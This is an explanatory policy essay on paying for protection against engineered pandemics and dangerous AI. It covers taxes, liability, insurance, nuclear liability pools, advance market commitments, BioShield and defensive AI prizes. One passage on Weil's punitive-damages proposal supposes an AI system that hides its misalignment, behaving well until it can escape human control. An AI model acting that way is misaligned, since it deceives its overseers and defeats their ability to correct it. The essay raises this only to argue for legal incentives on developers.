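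At least one activity in biotechnology would be easier to tax. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has requested part of a dangerous pathogen. Nielsen reports that roughly 80% of synthetic DNA is made by members of an industry consortium that screens orders voluntarily. A government could tax unscreened orders. For an honest customer, screened DNA is an almost perfect substitute for unscreened DNA, so even a small tax should move most of the remaining business to companies that screen, and encourage research into cheaper screening. The tax wouldn't stop a terrorist, who would pay it. One dangerous order could be enough for a catastrophe, so the government would also need to prohibit the most hazardous sequences.

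### Defences that nobody buys

In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, scientists who leave the dirty field can only move to the clean one, but real scientists have many other choices. A tax on risky virus experiments, for example, could reduce the hazard without producing any defence. Some researchers might develop vaccines against rare pandemics, but many more would probably move to cancer drugs or weight-loss treatments, which have paying customers.

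A subsidy on profits helps only when there are profits to increase. A large enough subsidy could make the pandemic vaccine in the earlier example profitable enough to develop, because the company could expect some sales. A public early-warning system that earns nothing would receive no money from the subsidy, however high the percentage.

Acemoglu and colleagues recognised this limit. They note that some geoengineering methods, such as ways to help the environment recover faster from pollution, would be pure public goods, which no company in their model would research without government help. They therefore studied only technologies that private companies might develop. Many of the defences against engineered pandemics and dangerous AI are also pure public goods, so a government has to pay for the research itself or promise to buy the result.

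## Can liability and insurance price rare disasters?

A tax on danger requires officials to estimate harm before it happens. Under liability, a court measures the damage afterward and orders whoever caused it to pay. Suppose a product causes $10 million of damage a year, and a new safety feature would halve it. If the manufacturer has to pay for the damage, it should be willing to spend up to $5 million a year on the feature, even if nobody in government knows that such a feature is possible. Other firms also have a reason to invent a cheaper one.

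How much safety research liability encourages depends on the legal standard. Under negligence, the usual American standard for accidents, victims have to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care. A company can often defend itself by showing that it took the same precautions as its careful competitors, so it gains little from discovering a better one. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, so any discovery that prevents harm saves it money.

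*Beyond risk-benefit analysis* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Snyder-Beattie, 2016) cites evidence that liability has improved workplace safety and medicine. Accidents in those fields are fairly common, and the defendant can usually pay. Liability mostly rewards safety technologies. A laboratory that must pay for its own leaks will buy better containment, but liability gives it no reason to develop a vaccine against someone else's virus.

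### Damage larger than the company

Suppose an AI company is worth $50 billion and runs a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected damage is $1 billion a year. But the owners can't lose more than the company is worth, so their own expected loss is only $50 million a year, or 5% of the total. A safety measure that cost $200 million a year and halved the risk would reduce the expected damage by $500 million a year but the owners' expected loss by only $25 million, so the company wouldn't buy it.

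Legal scholars call this the judgement-proof problem. Strict liability doesn't solve it, because the example already assumes the company pays everything it has. A start-up worth $500 million that took the same risk would bear even less, just 0.05% of the expected damage. This gives large companies a reason to put their most dangerous work in separate firms with few assets.

### Charging for near misses

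The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. He proposes making companies pay earlier, through punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. If an AI system did limited harm in a way that could have been far worse, the court would add a sum for the catastrophe the company had risked. *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, in Noema, gives the example of a drug company whose AI system reveals its misalignment by doing harm. A system that better understood its situation might have behaved well until it had a chance to escape human control.

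In the earlier example, the company does not bear $950 million of the expected damage. Suppose the same flaw also has a 10% chance each year of causing a near miss. Punitive damages of $9.5 billion per near miss would add 10% × $9.5 billion = $950 million a year to the company's expected costs, which would then match the full expected damage. The company could afford to pay these damages, so the threat of them is credible.

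If the annual chance of a near miss were only 1%, the award would have to be $95 billion, which is more than the company is worth. The company would then face about 55% of the true cost. The method works fully only if the annual chance of a near miss is at least 1.9%.

Weil recognises that companies might eliminate near misses without making a catastrophe much less likely. A developer that halved its near misses by fixing only the visible failures would cut its expected punitive damages from $950 million to $475 million without making a catastrophe any less likely. In the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he answers that the formula should depend heavily on how closely the two risks are correlated, so that damages are high where preventing the small harm also tends to prevent the large one. That principle is right, but a court would have to estimate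 the connection between an accident and a catastrophe that has never happened.

The court would also need a probability for the catastrophe, and the forecasters in Clancy's tournament disagreed enormously about such probabilities. The court would at least have a real failure to study, unlike a tax official setting a rate in advance. Constitutional law is another obstacle in the United States, where the Supreme Court indicated in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. If the near miss did $20 million of damage, an award of $9.5 billion would be 475 times that amount.

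An award that large also gives companies a strong reason to hide an accident. Courts could reduce the award for companies that report an accident promptly and increase it for those that hide it, but neither rule helps if the victims never learn that an AI system was responsible.

Weil, writing for LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, accepts that liability has trouble with disasters that may give no warning. He also thinks it can't address the harm a company does by pushing its rivals to move faster and take less care. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued that liability should mostly fill gaps until governments regulate advanced AI. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) disagrees because he thinks liability directly addresses the central problem, which is that developers impose risks on other people. His case is good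 for hazards that cause many small accidents before a large one, but the other three have the better argument for a catastrophe without near misses.

### Insurance for dangerous experiments

A government can also require companies to carry more insurance than they are worth. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, a summary of a talk by Weil, describes an insurance requirement that rises with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. If the $50 billion company had to carry $200 billion of cover, its insurer would expect to pay out $200 million a year and would charge at least that much. Together with the owners' existing expected loss of $50 million a year, that premium would make the company bear a quarter of the expected damage.

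Insurance premiums improve safety only if the insurer can tell careful companies from careless ones. If both pay the same premium, neither lowers its premium by being careful, and insured companies may even take more risks because the insurer will cover their losses. A deductible, the part of each loss that the company pays itself, preserves some of the incentive to be careful.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues applied this idea to experiments that could make viruses such as influenza more dangerous. The US government paused funding for some of this research in October 2014 and commissioned a review from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. The firm tentatively estimated the risk of accidents, but it could describe the benefits and the risk of deliberate misuse only in words. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore proposed letting scientific reviewers judge the benefits and adding the expected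 damage to the price of each grant.

In a hypothetical example, an experiment costs $500,000 and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion pandemic. Its expected damage is $10 million, which brings its full cost to $10.5 million. Another method costs $1 million but has only a 1 in 10 million chance of causing the same pandemic, so its full cost is $1.1 million. Today the first method looks half as expensive to the funder. If the price included the risk, the first method would be almost ten times as expensive as the second, and the laboratory would have a reason to look for an even safer method.

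One way to set the price is to make laboratories strictly liable and require them to buy insurance. Many universities now cover their own losses instead, which is sensible for small accidents but not for a pandemic that would cost more than they own. A commercial insurer would lose money if it underestimated the risk, so it has a reason to estimate it accurately. But even the largest reinsurers, the companies that insure other insurers, couldn't pay for a severe pandemic. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest capping the whole industry's liability at a high figure, and subsidising the risk models if the market is too small to pay for them.

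The other way is for a public body to commission the estimates and collect the money itself. Unlike with a bond, the laboratory would not get its money back if nothing went wrong, so the payment would work much like a Pigouvian tax. It could fund the health and disaster agencies that would have to deal with an outbreak. Politics could distort the estimates, because no insurer would have its own money at stake. But nobody would need to prove afterwards which laboratory caused a disaster. This is an important advantage, because investigators still disagree about whether Covid came from a laboratory, and a terrorist could use published results without leaving any trace of their source.

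### What did the nuclear liability cap do?

The United States has tried capped liability with pooled insurance. In the 1950s, companies were reluctant to build nuclear power stations because an accident could bankrupt them, and insurers would offer only $60 million of cover. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of government cover and limited total liability to the combined $560 million. Congress later replaced most of the government's share with an industry-funded pool. It also made reactor operators responsible for paying claims even if a supplier caused the accident, and barred them from using some legal defences after a serious accident.

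Under the Price-Anderson Act, each US nuclear power site has had to carry $500 million of private insurance since 2024. If an accident costs more, the owners of every covered reactor contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, in annual instalments. The two layers together provide roughly $16 billion. Above that, the companies owe nothing and Congress has to decide what to do. In 2024, Congress extended the Act to the end of 2065.

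Supporters argue that the pool compensates victims and encourages safety. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, including emergency money for families who had left the area. No American accident has yet required the second layer, under which every owner might have to pay for another's accident. This shared liability gives each owner a reason to care how the others run their plants. Soon after Three Mile Island, the industry set up a body to inspect its members' plants, though the industry was also under heavy pressure from regulators and the public.

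Critics see this arrangement as a subsidy to risk. The Fukushima accident in 2011 led to more than 10 trillion yen in compensation, several times the size of the American pool. If an accident did $200 billion of damage, the pool would cover 8% of it, and victims or taxpayers would bear the rest. Estimates of the subsidy vary widely because they depend on the chance of an accident that has never happened in the United States. In 1990, the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated the subsidy at about $22 million per reactor a year. A later correction to their method reduced this to $2.3 million, and in 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated about $600,000.

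The American cap on nuclear liability subsidises reactors compared with full liability, but full liability can't make companies pay more than they have. Japan had no cap, and its government still had to rescue Fukushima's owner. The American pool draws on the whole industry, so it probably provides more money than a single bankrupt operator would.

The pool is weaker as an incentive, because a careless owner contributes no more per reactor than a careful one, even if the accident happens at its own plant. The owners of Three Mile Island had a much stronger reason to avoid the accident, since they lost the reactor and the clean-up cost about $1 billion. An AI company that loses control of a model may lose no property. If five developers each pledged $20 billion, they could cover a tenth of a $1 trillion disaster, far more than insurers now offer. But to encourage caution, each company's contribution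 would have to depend on how safely it worked.

### Who should pay when AI does the harm?

Price-Anderson concentrates liability on one party, whereas Vitalik Buterin would spread liability for AI over its users, the deployers who offer it as a service and the developers who build it. He supports liability because it is less likely than detailed rules to become outdated. For example, California's proposed AI safety bill of 2024 covered models that cost over $100 million to train, but a Chinese company soon trained DeepSeek-V3, a leading model, for about $6 million.

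Buterin would first make users liable, because they decide what an AI system does. If they have to pay for harm, they will prefer tools that keep responding to their instructions over agents that act alone. User liability would also give developers less reason to keep their models secret or monitor their customers than developer liability would. Some users may be poor or anonymous, but Buterin argues that the average customer isn't, so developers would still compete to offer products that don't expose users to lawsuits. He accepts that someone with more money must be liable too, so he would include deployers and developers.

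Liability is hard to apply to open-source models, which anyone can download and alter. Buterin thinks this is manageable because the most powerful models will probably be closed. He summarises his approach as a tax on control, under which people who keep control of what they build must use some of it for society's purposes. Such a tax would not cover someone who gives up control of a dangerous model by releasing it.

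He also suggests that if an AI system takes over equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe, the equipment's owners should be liable. This would fund defensive technology as well as safety technology, because data centres and biology laboratories would have to buy better security against other people's AI. The rule could be harsh on a hospital that no reasonable spending would have protected, so it would need to allow for what an owner could realistically do.

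Adding more defendants can weaken incentives if a court divides the damages among them. Suppose a developer could prevent $9 million of expected harm for $5 million. If it is liable for all of the harm, it will do so. If it shares liability equally with a deployer and a user, it won't, because spending the $5 million would save it only $3 million. Making each party liable for the full amount, and letting victims collect from whoever can pay, avoids this problem. Neither rule works against armed forces, which Buterin considers the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster and largely above the law.

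### AI law and insurance in late 2026

The Trump administration has favoured liability over new safety rules. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the White House's former lead AI adviser, think existing liability law would work better. Legal experts told Eastland that existing law may be too weak. Courts have few precedents on how careful an AI developer must be, or on how to divide responsibility between the developer and a user whose instructions also shaped what the system did.

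Members of Congress have proposed several ways to settle this:

- Senate negotiators drafted a duty of care for AI companies, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
- Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking, under both civil and criminal law, as Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reported.
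- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three members of the House, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call its liability regime ambitious. The regime fits cases where an agent breaks into a stranger's computers unprompted, but it fits less well when a model gives a terrorist the help he asked for. The sponsors also want civil penalties for companies that break the bill's rules (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A penalty can apply before anyone is hurt, which liability usually can't. None of these proposals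 had become law by early December, and even if they do, developers who are held liable may not be able to pay.

The European Commission has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, but *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such a law after recent incidents with AI agents. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers pay for defects without proof of negligence. It compensates only individuals, so a company hacked by an AI agent would have to rely on other laws. National courts are also setting precedents. In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves (Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*).

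Insurers have been trying to limit their exposure to AI. S&P Global reports that AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American asked regulators for permission to restrict cover for AI claims. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has produced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Two apply to bodily injury and property damage. Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals, according to Carrier Management (2026). Nobody yet knows how many insurers will use these exclusions. Some may prefer to charge extra for the risk, and older policies may cover AI because they don't mention it.

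Developers can't buy nearly enough cover. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million is 0.03% of a $1 trillion disaster. According to EconoFact, some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money instead. This would help pay for ordinary lawsuits, but it wouldn't increase the most a company can lose.

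An exclusion can strengthen the incentive for safety, because a business that has to pay for its own AI accidents has more reason to prevent them than one with a cheap policy whose premium doesn't reflect the risk. But for damage that exceeds the business's assets, an exclusion means that nobody prices the risk. AI lawsuits rose by 137% from 2024 to 2025, but most have concerned matters such as copyright, privacy and discrimination, so they give insurers little help in estimating the chance of an engineered pandemic.

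### Does liability stop good research too?

A company that pays for all the harm from an invention, but earns only part of its benefit, may abandon it even when the benefit exceeds the harm. Suppose a medical AI system would bring society $1 billion of benefits and cause $200 million of expected harm, while its developer could earn $100 million. Under strict liability, the developer would expect to lose $100 million, so it would drop a project with a net benefit to society of $800 million.

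Liability can discourage companies from supplying protective technology. In 1976 insurers refused to cover the makers of a swine flu vaccine, and the companies would not supply it until the US government accepted the liability. In the 1980s lawsuits over childhood vaccines drove several manufacturers out of the market. Congress responded in 1986 with a fund, financed by a small tax on each dose, that compensates injured people without requiring them to prove negligence. Congress also gave the manufacturers considerable protection from lawsuits.

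A government can pay developers separately for the benefits they don't capture. This is better than weakening liability for everyone, which would favour dangerous projects along with useful ones. In the example, a subsidy of just over $100 million would make the medical system profitable while preserving its developer's incentive to reduce the harm. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues similarly propose raising life science budgets to cover the new insurance costs of pathogen research. Total research need not fall, but risky projects would lose their hidden advantage over safe ones.

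They also warn against penalising laboratories that report accidents promptly, since other laboratories learn from those reports. Raising premiums after every report would discourage researchers from reporting accidents. Insurers could instead base premiums on inspections and equipment, and charge more when they discover that a laboratory concealed an accident.

Shielding vaccine makers from liability is easier to justify than shielding AI developers. Regulators test each vaccine before approving it, so Congress can protect a short list of products whose main effects are known. No comparable test shows that an AI system is mainly defensive, so nearly every developer could claim protection.

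## How can governments pay for protective technologies?

Taxes and liability make hazardous technology less profitable, but they don't create demand for protective technology. A government can buy the protective technology itself or fund the research. Push funding, such as a grant, leaves the cost of failure with taxpayers, while pull funding, such as a prize, leaves it with the developer. Pull funding also lets developers use what they know about their own chances of success to decide whether to attempt a project.

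Suppose a vaccine project costs $300 million and its developer claims a 20% chance of success. A grant costs the government $300 million whether or not the project succeeds. A prize would have to be $1.5 billion for the developer to break even, which at a 20% chance of success gives the government the same expected cost. But if the developer privately thinks the chance is only 5%, it will still accept the grant, while the prize has an expected value to it of only $75 million, so it will not pursue the prize. In *Advance Market Commitments*, Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020) see pull funding, which pays for results as a prize does, as a way to address the government's having less information than developers, though they want it to supplement grants rather than replace them.

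Prizes also have drawbacks. If investors pay the $300 million at the start, wait ten years and want a return of 10% a year, the prize has to be $3.9 billion. Governments can borrow at lower rates, so grants often make more sense for slow research. Universities and small firms may be unable to pay for the work in advance. For some defences, nobody can write a good prize specification. A funder can test whether a vaccine produces antibodies, but there is no agreed test for whether a method could control a superintelligent AI.

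### How does an advance market commitment work?

An advance market commitment is a form of pull funding meant to solve what economists call the hold-up problem. Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster proposed it in 2004 for vaccines against diseases such as malaria, which mainly affect poor countries.

Suppose a vaccine factory costs $400 million to build and produces 20 million doses a year for ten years, and each dose costs another $2 to make. The company needs at least $4 a dose to break even. Once the factory exists, though, a health ministry can offer $2.50, and the company will do better to accept than to leave the factory idle, even though it would lose $300 million overall. A company that expects this won't build the factory, even if the ministry would have agreed to $4 beforehand.

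Under an advance market commitment, donors sign a contract before the company builds the factory. They might promise to add $5 a dose to the price of the first 50 million doses, from a fixed fund of $250 million. In return, the company agrees to charge no more than $3 a dose for the full ten years. It earns $200 million above its production costs from the $3 price and $250 million from the top-ups. The total of $450 million is $50 million more than the factory cost. The fixed fund limits what the donors can lose, and the price cap stops the company from raising its price above $3 if it becomes the only supplier. If nobody develops a suitable vaccine, the donors pay nothing.

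The company has to believe the promise. If it sees a one in five chance that the donors will back out, the top-ups are worth only $200 million to it and its expected profit disappears. The commitment therefore needs a binding contract and money that a later government can't easily withdraw.

In the example, the company could instead build a factory a quarter of the size for $100 million. It would still collect the whole $250 million, only more slowly, and would profit by $200 million instead of $50 million. Kremer and colleagues therefore recommend tying each company's share of the fund to the capacity it promises. The small factory would then receive a quarter of the fund and earn $12.5 million, so the company would prefer the large one.

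### What did the pneumococcal commitment achieve?

In 2007 five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to the first such commitment, for vaccines against pneumococcus. The World Health Organization estimated that this bacterium was killing more than 700,000 children under five each year in developing countries. Gavi, an international alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries, ran the scheme from 2009 in 73 countries. Companies signed ten-year contracts to supply the vaccine for no more than $3.50 a dose, and their share of the fund depended on how much of the projected need of 200 million doses a year they promised to meet. Pfizer and GSK each began by promising 30 million doses a year, which entitled each to 15% of the fund, or $225 million, paid as an extra $3.50 on about the first fifth of their doses.

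By 2020 more than 150 million children had received the vaccine, which saved an estimated 700,000 lives. Gavi (2020) reported that the vaccine reached poorer countries a year after rich ones, compared with a typical delay of ten years.

The 700,000 lives are the vaccine's estimated total effect, and some of those children would have received it without the commitment. Kremer and colleagues, who helped to design the scheme, acknowledge that they have no valid counterfactual, so they compare the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without an advance commitment. Coverage in Gavi's countries caught up with the global rate almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine. If the pneumococcal vaccine had spread as slowly as the rotavirus vaccine, 67 million fewer infants would have received it. This is useful evidence, but the two vaccines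 differ in other ways, and governments may have been keener to prevent pneumonia.

The final evaluation published by Gavi used three other vaccines for comparison and concluded that the commitment probably raised coverage, although demand might have been high anyway. It found no evidence that the commitment sped up research on the vaccines already in development. *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020), by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, explains that a pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale since 2000 and rival companies had already begun work on theirs. The scheme is therefore good evidence that governments can get companies to mass-produce an existing defence. It is much weaker evidence that such a commitment can get companies to develop a new one, which differential technological development often needs.

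MSF also argues that the donors paid too much. The donors negotiated without knowing what the vaccine cost to make, and 82% of the fund went to Pfizer and GSK. Kremer and colleagues reply that underpaying is the worse mistake, because children go without the vaccine if a company refuses to take part. By their calculation, offering $3.50 was better than offering $2 even if the lower price carried only a 4% risk of refusal. They concede that this figure depends on what the donors would have done with the savings, and that at least one company would probably have accepted less. Their argument justifies some overpayment, but it doesn't justify negotiating without cost information, and MSF's proposal to require that information from manufacturers seems sensible.

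The Serum Institute of India, whose vaccine was much cheaper, signed a contract worth $75 million from the fund in June 2020. Usher (2020) reported in *Billion-dollar pneumonia vaccine fund closes after first non-Western firm wins tender* that two days later the donors moved all the remaining money, about $187 million, to a new fund for Covid vaccines. The donors broke no contract, and Covid was an emergency, but any other company that had been developing a vaccine in the hope of a share would get nothing. That gives developers a reason to distrust the next fund that donors announce.

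Covid offers better evidence that purchase promises can speed up research. Under Operation Warp Speed, the US government ordered $29.2 billion of vaccines, including a promise to pay Pfizer $2 billion for 100 million doses if its vaccine worked. Nagar, Cacodcar and Kesselheim (2025), in *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation*, think the orders probably sped up development. But companies already expected enormous demand, and they built on decades of publicly funded research. Nagar and colleagues conclude that purchase commitments need to be combined with grants for basic research.

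Politics may prevent governments from making these commitments for distant inventions, where they would help most. Such a promise costs little until someone succeeds, but by then the politician who made it has probably left office. Companies with a product close to market also have more reason to lobby than researchers with an early idea. Kremer and colleagues suggest launching several commitments together, so that quick successes make the long-term commitments easier to defend.

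### A guaranteed buyer for products without a market

A top-up on each dose works badly for a vaccine against a rare pandemic. In the earlier example, a top-up of $5 a dose would cover the company's expected loss, but the company would probably still sell nothing before its patent ran out. A government can remove this risk by buying doses for a stockpile as soon as they are ready.

The United States has paid for protective technologies through Project BioShield since 2004. After the attacks of 2001, drug companies told the government that they had little reason to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on treatments for anthrax or smallpox. Congress set aside $5.6 billion for ten years of purchases. Under current rules, the health department can agree to buy a product up to ten years before delivery, and can pay up to half of the contract's value early as the company reaches agreed milestones.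 It can make these agreements only for threats that the Department of Homeland Security has formally judged serious enough to affect national security.

The first large contract failed. In 2004 the department promised the company VaxGen $879 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine within three years. The department cancelled the contract in 2006 after VaxGen missed a milestone. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act*, VaxGen kept only about $2 million, which it had spent on security upgrades. The contract protected taxpayers, as pull funding should, but the country still had no new vaccine. The department bought almost 29 million doses of the existing vaccine from another company for $700 million.

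VaxGen's failure pointed to a gap between laboratory research, which the government funded with grants, and finished products, which it promised to buy. In response to problems with BioShield, Congress created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) in 2006 to pay for the expensive steps in between. Much of the money came from BioShield. Congress withdrew or transferred $2.3 billion of the original $5.6 billion, and about 80% of that went to advanced development. The government thus converted part of its promise to buy into push funding. This was probably a better use of the money, but it also showed companies that Congress could shrink a ten-year fund at any time. When the fund expired in 2013, Congress switched to yearly budgets, which developers say make it harder to attract investors.

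ASPR's *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee* (2026), a budget request from the office that runs BioShield and BARDA, reports that BARDA had supported 109 regulatory approvals by January 2026, up from 42 in an earlier ASPR review. BioShield had invested in 39 products since 2007 and delivered 27 of them, although a table in the same document puts deliveries at 34. Doctors have used some of these products in outbreaks, including smallpox vaccines against mpox and treatments for Ebola. But approvals don't show how much safer the country is, and the government has to keep paying to replace stockpiles as they expire.

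The years without an attack make the programme easier to cut. For 2027, the Trump administration asked Congress to cut BARDA's research funding by 31%, from $944 million to $654 million, and BioShield's budget from $850 million to $725 million. It also proposed ending a $10 million budget for "Disease X", a placeholder name for a pathogen that nobody has identified. The request would still fund treatments and vaccine technologies that could work against several threats. But a company deciding whether to spend ten years developing a defence has to guess what the government will fund over that period.

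Governments can also pay for a protective technology to be available, rather than for each use. Doctors should use new antibiotics rarely, because bacteria become resistant to them with use, so a company paid by the dose earns little from a good one. *Pandemic preparedness* describes a British scheme that pays £10 million a year for each of two antibiotics, regardless of how much the health service uses. A government could pay for spare vaccine factories or emergency software teams in the same way. It would have to test them regularly, because a supplier could save money by letting its preparations lapse while still being paid.

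Priority review vouchers reward developers without direct public spending. Since 2007, a company that wins US approval for a drug against certain neglected diseases has received a voucher for faster review of another drug. The regulator aims to finish the faster review in about six months instead of ten. Companies can sell the vouchers, and a firm with a drug that will earn $1 billion a year may pay a lot for an extra four months of sales. Prices have ranged from $67.5 million to $350 million. Congress extended the vouchers to defences against biological and other attacks in 2016, then let that extension lapse in 2023.

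Vouchers are a crude incentive because the reward depends on the market for vouchers and not on the value of the new drug. One company received a voucher in 2014 for miltefosine, which other countries had already used for years to treat a parasitic disease, and later sold the voucher for $125 million. The regulator also has to staff each fast review, possibly by delaying its work on other drugs.

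### A prize for defensive software

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. Teams had to build AI systems that find and fix security flaws in open-source software without human help. Hospitals, banks and power companies rely on this software, but many of its maintainers are unpaid, so few maintainers can afford expensive protection.

DARPA (2024) set the total prize money for its AI Cyber Challenge at $29.5 million. Seven of 42 teams reached the final in August 2025, and the winner received $4 million. Each finalist got $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models, and its system ran on its own for about 143 hours. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in real programs. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of them (86%) and fixed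 43 (68%). They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied fixes for 11. In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems had found 37% of the planted flaws and fixed 25%.

The competition's scoring rules show how a funder can reward defence over attack. Finding flaws helps attackers as well as defenders, but only defenders need to fix them. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) explain in *SoK*, a study of the competition, that a working fix earned up to six points and proof of a flaw at most two. Teams lost points for inaccurate answers, which would waste a maintainer's time. In the semifinal, a fix counted only if the same team had first proved the flaw, which penalised systems that were good at repairs but poor at discovery. The organisers corrected this in the final, where they tested each fix against the proofs from every team.

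DARPA put the average cost of a task at $152, but its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts a proof, a fix, a judgement on someone else's bug report or a bundle of linked findings as a task. The seven teams spent $359,000 in total on computing and language models, or about $6,600 for each of the 54 different flaws they fixed, planted and real. This overstates the cost of using one system, because the teams often fixed the same flaws. It also leaves out the two years of work that went into building the systems.

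Finalists had to release their systems as open-source software, so the prize money paid for tools that anyone can use. Four did so on the day of the results, and the others agreed to follow. Attackers can also use the code to look for flaws, so the release helps defenders only if they find and install fixes quickly. DARPA and a partner health agency added $1.4 million to help teams integrate the tools into important software. That is less than 5% of the prize money, which seems low because a fix protects nobody until a maintainer accepts it and users such as hospitals install it.

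### Research agencies and the money they have

An agency can keep staff who understand a hazard and fund several approaches to it, whereas a prize may end after two years. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), set up in 2023 partly on DARPA's model, has put £59 million into a programme called Safeguarded AI. Its researchers want an AI system to prove mathematically that the plans it produces meet a safety requirement. A simpler program would check the proof before anyone acted on the plan. The operator of an electricity network could then use an AI controller without having to trust it. The proof would cover only what the mathematical model of the network includes, so a mistake in the model could still cause a blackout.

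ARIA's programme is push funding for work that companies might neglect, since a developer can sell a capable AI system without such a proof. British funding for biological defence can be much smaller. UK Defence Innovation's *Biosecurity Frontiers* (2026) offered up to £2 million in total for detecting outbreaks, using AI to develop tests and treatments, and improving protective equipment. UK Defence Innovation expected to fund five to seven projects for no more than 12 months each. Applicants had to outline what would come next, but UK Defence Innovation did not promise to buy successful products, so a small firm that built a good pathogen detector would still have to find a customer.

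| Programme | Money | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Operation Warp Speed | $29.2 billion in vaccine orders | Covid vaccines |
| Pneumococcal commitment | $1.5 billion | Top-ups for an existing type of vaccine |
| Project BioShield, 2026 | $850 million | Late development and stockpiles |
| Safeguarded AI | £59 million | Research on provably safe AI |
| AI Cyber Challenge | $29.5 million | Prizes for software that fixes flaws |
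| Biosecurity Frontiers | Up to £2 million | Short development projects |

Anthropic alone has committed roughly $800 billion to computing power, about ten thousand times the budget of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme. This overstates the gap, because the company will spend the money over many years, use much of the computing to serve paying customers, and may use some for safety research. But even if only 1% went on making models more capable, that would be $8 billion, about a hundred times the programme's budget.

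The largest sum in the table came after a pandemic had begun. Before a disaster, even modest requests can look ambitious next to current funding. For example, the think tank IFP wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year, more than eight times the most it could receive in 2026.

### Should a fixed share go to safety?

Some researchers want a rule that makes safety spending grow with the industry. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others, called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. It estimated that only 1–3% of AI publications were about safety.

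Setting a fixed share, unlike setting a danger tax, doesn't require agreement on the probability of a catastrophe. The money for safety also rises automatically when a company expands. But the figure of a third reflects a judgement about priorities rather than a calculation, and the rule's effect depends on what counts as safety.

Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on AI research, including $300 million on work that an independent expert would call safety. The rule requires it to spend $3.33 billion on safety. The company also spends $2.5 billion on making its models follow instructions and avoid embarrassing answers. If it relabels that work as safety, its reported safety spending rises to $2.8 billion and it needs only $533 million more. Relabeling would meet more than 80% of the new obligation without changing the company's research.

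The company could also shrink the budget the rule applies to. If it moved $9.1 billion into "product development" or a foreign subsidiary, its official research budget would be $900 million and the original $300 million would be a third of it. Or it could charge its safety team twice as much for the same chips. Each trick would need a different rule to stop it, and officials would know far less than the company about what its researchers do.

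A government could avoid the first and third of these tricks by making companies pay into an independent fund instead of spending the money themselves. The fund could award grants and prizes to outside researchers. Companies would still try to shrink the budget used to calculate their payments, and outside researchers might not get the access they need to study the most advanced models. A narrower rule could let companies count only money spent on named tasks, such as tests by outside evaluators, whose invoices an auditor can check. This rule would exclude some valuable research but would be much harder to cheat.

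Spending is also a poor measure of danger. DeepSeek-V3 cost about $6 million to train, so a third of that would have paid for $2 million of safety work on one of the leading models of its time. As training methods improve, a fixed share of spending could provide less money for protection against the same capability.

### Raising defence in step with capability

A different rule, sometimes called defensive co-scaling, would raise spending on defence as AI becomes more capable, whatever the AI costs to build. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) supports the basic idea with a model of a company that uses AI and may suffer a security breach. If θ is the AI's capability and λ is the size of the loss from a breach, the company should spend √(λθ) − 1 on defence for each unit of AI it uses, or nothing if λθ is 1 or less.

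When λθ is 4, the company should spend 1 unit on defence for each unit of AI. If capability then rises fourfold, it should spend 3. Any single ratio would be too high for weak systems or too low for strong ones. The company in the model counts only its own losses, so it would raise its spending as AI improved but still spend too little. If a breach did 25 times as much damage to society as to the company, the right amount at the original capability level would be 9 units instead of 1.

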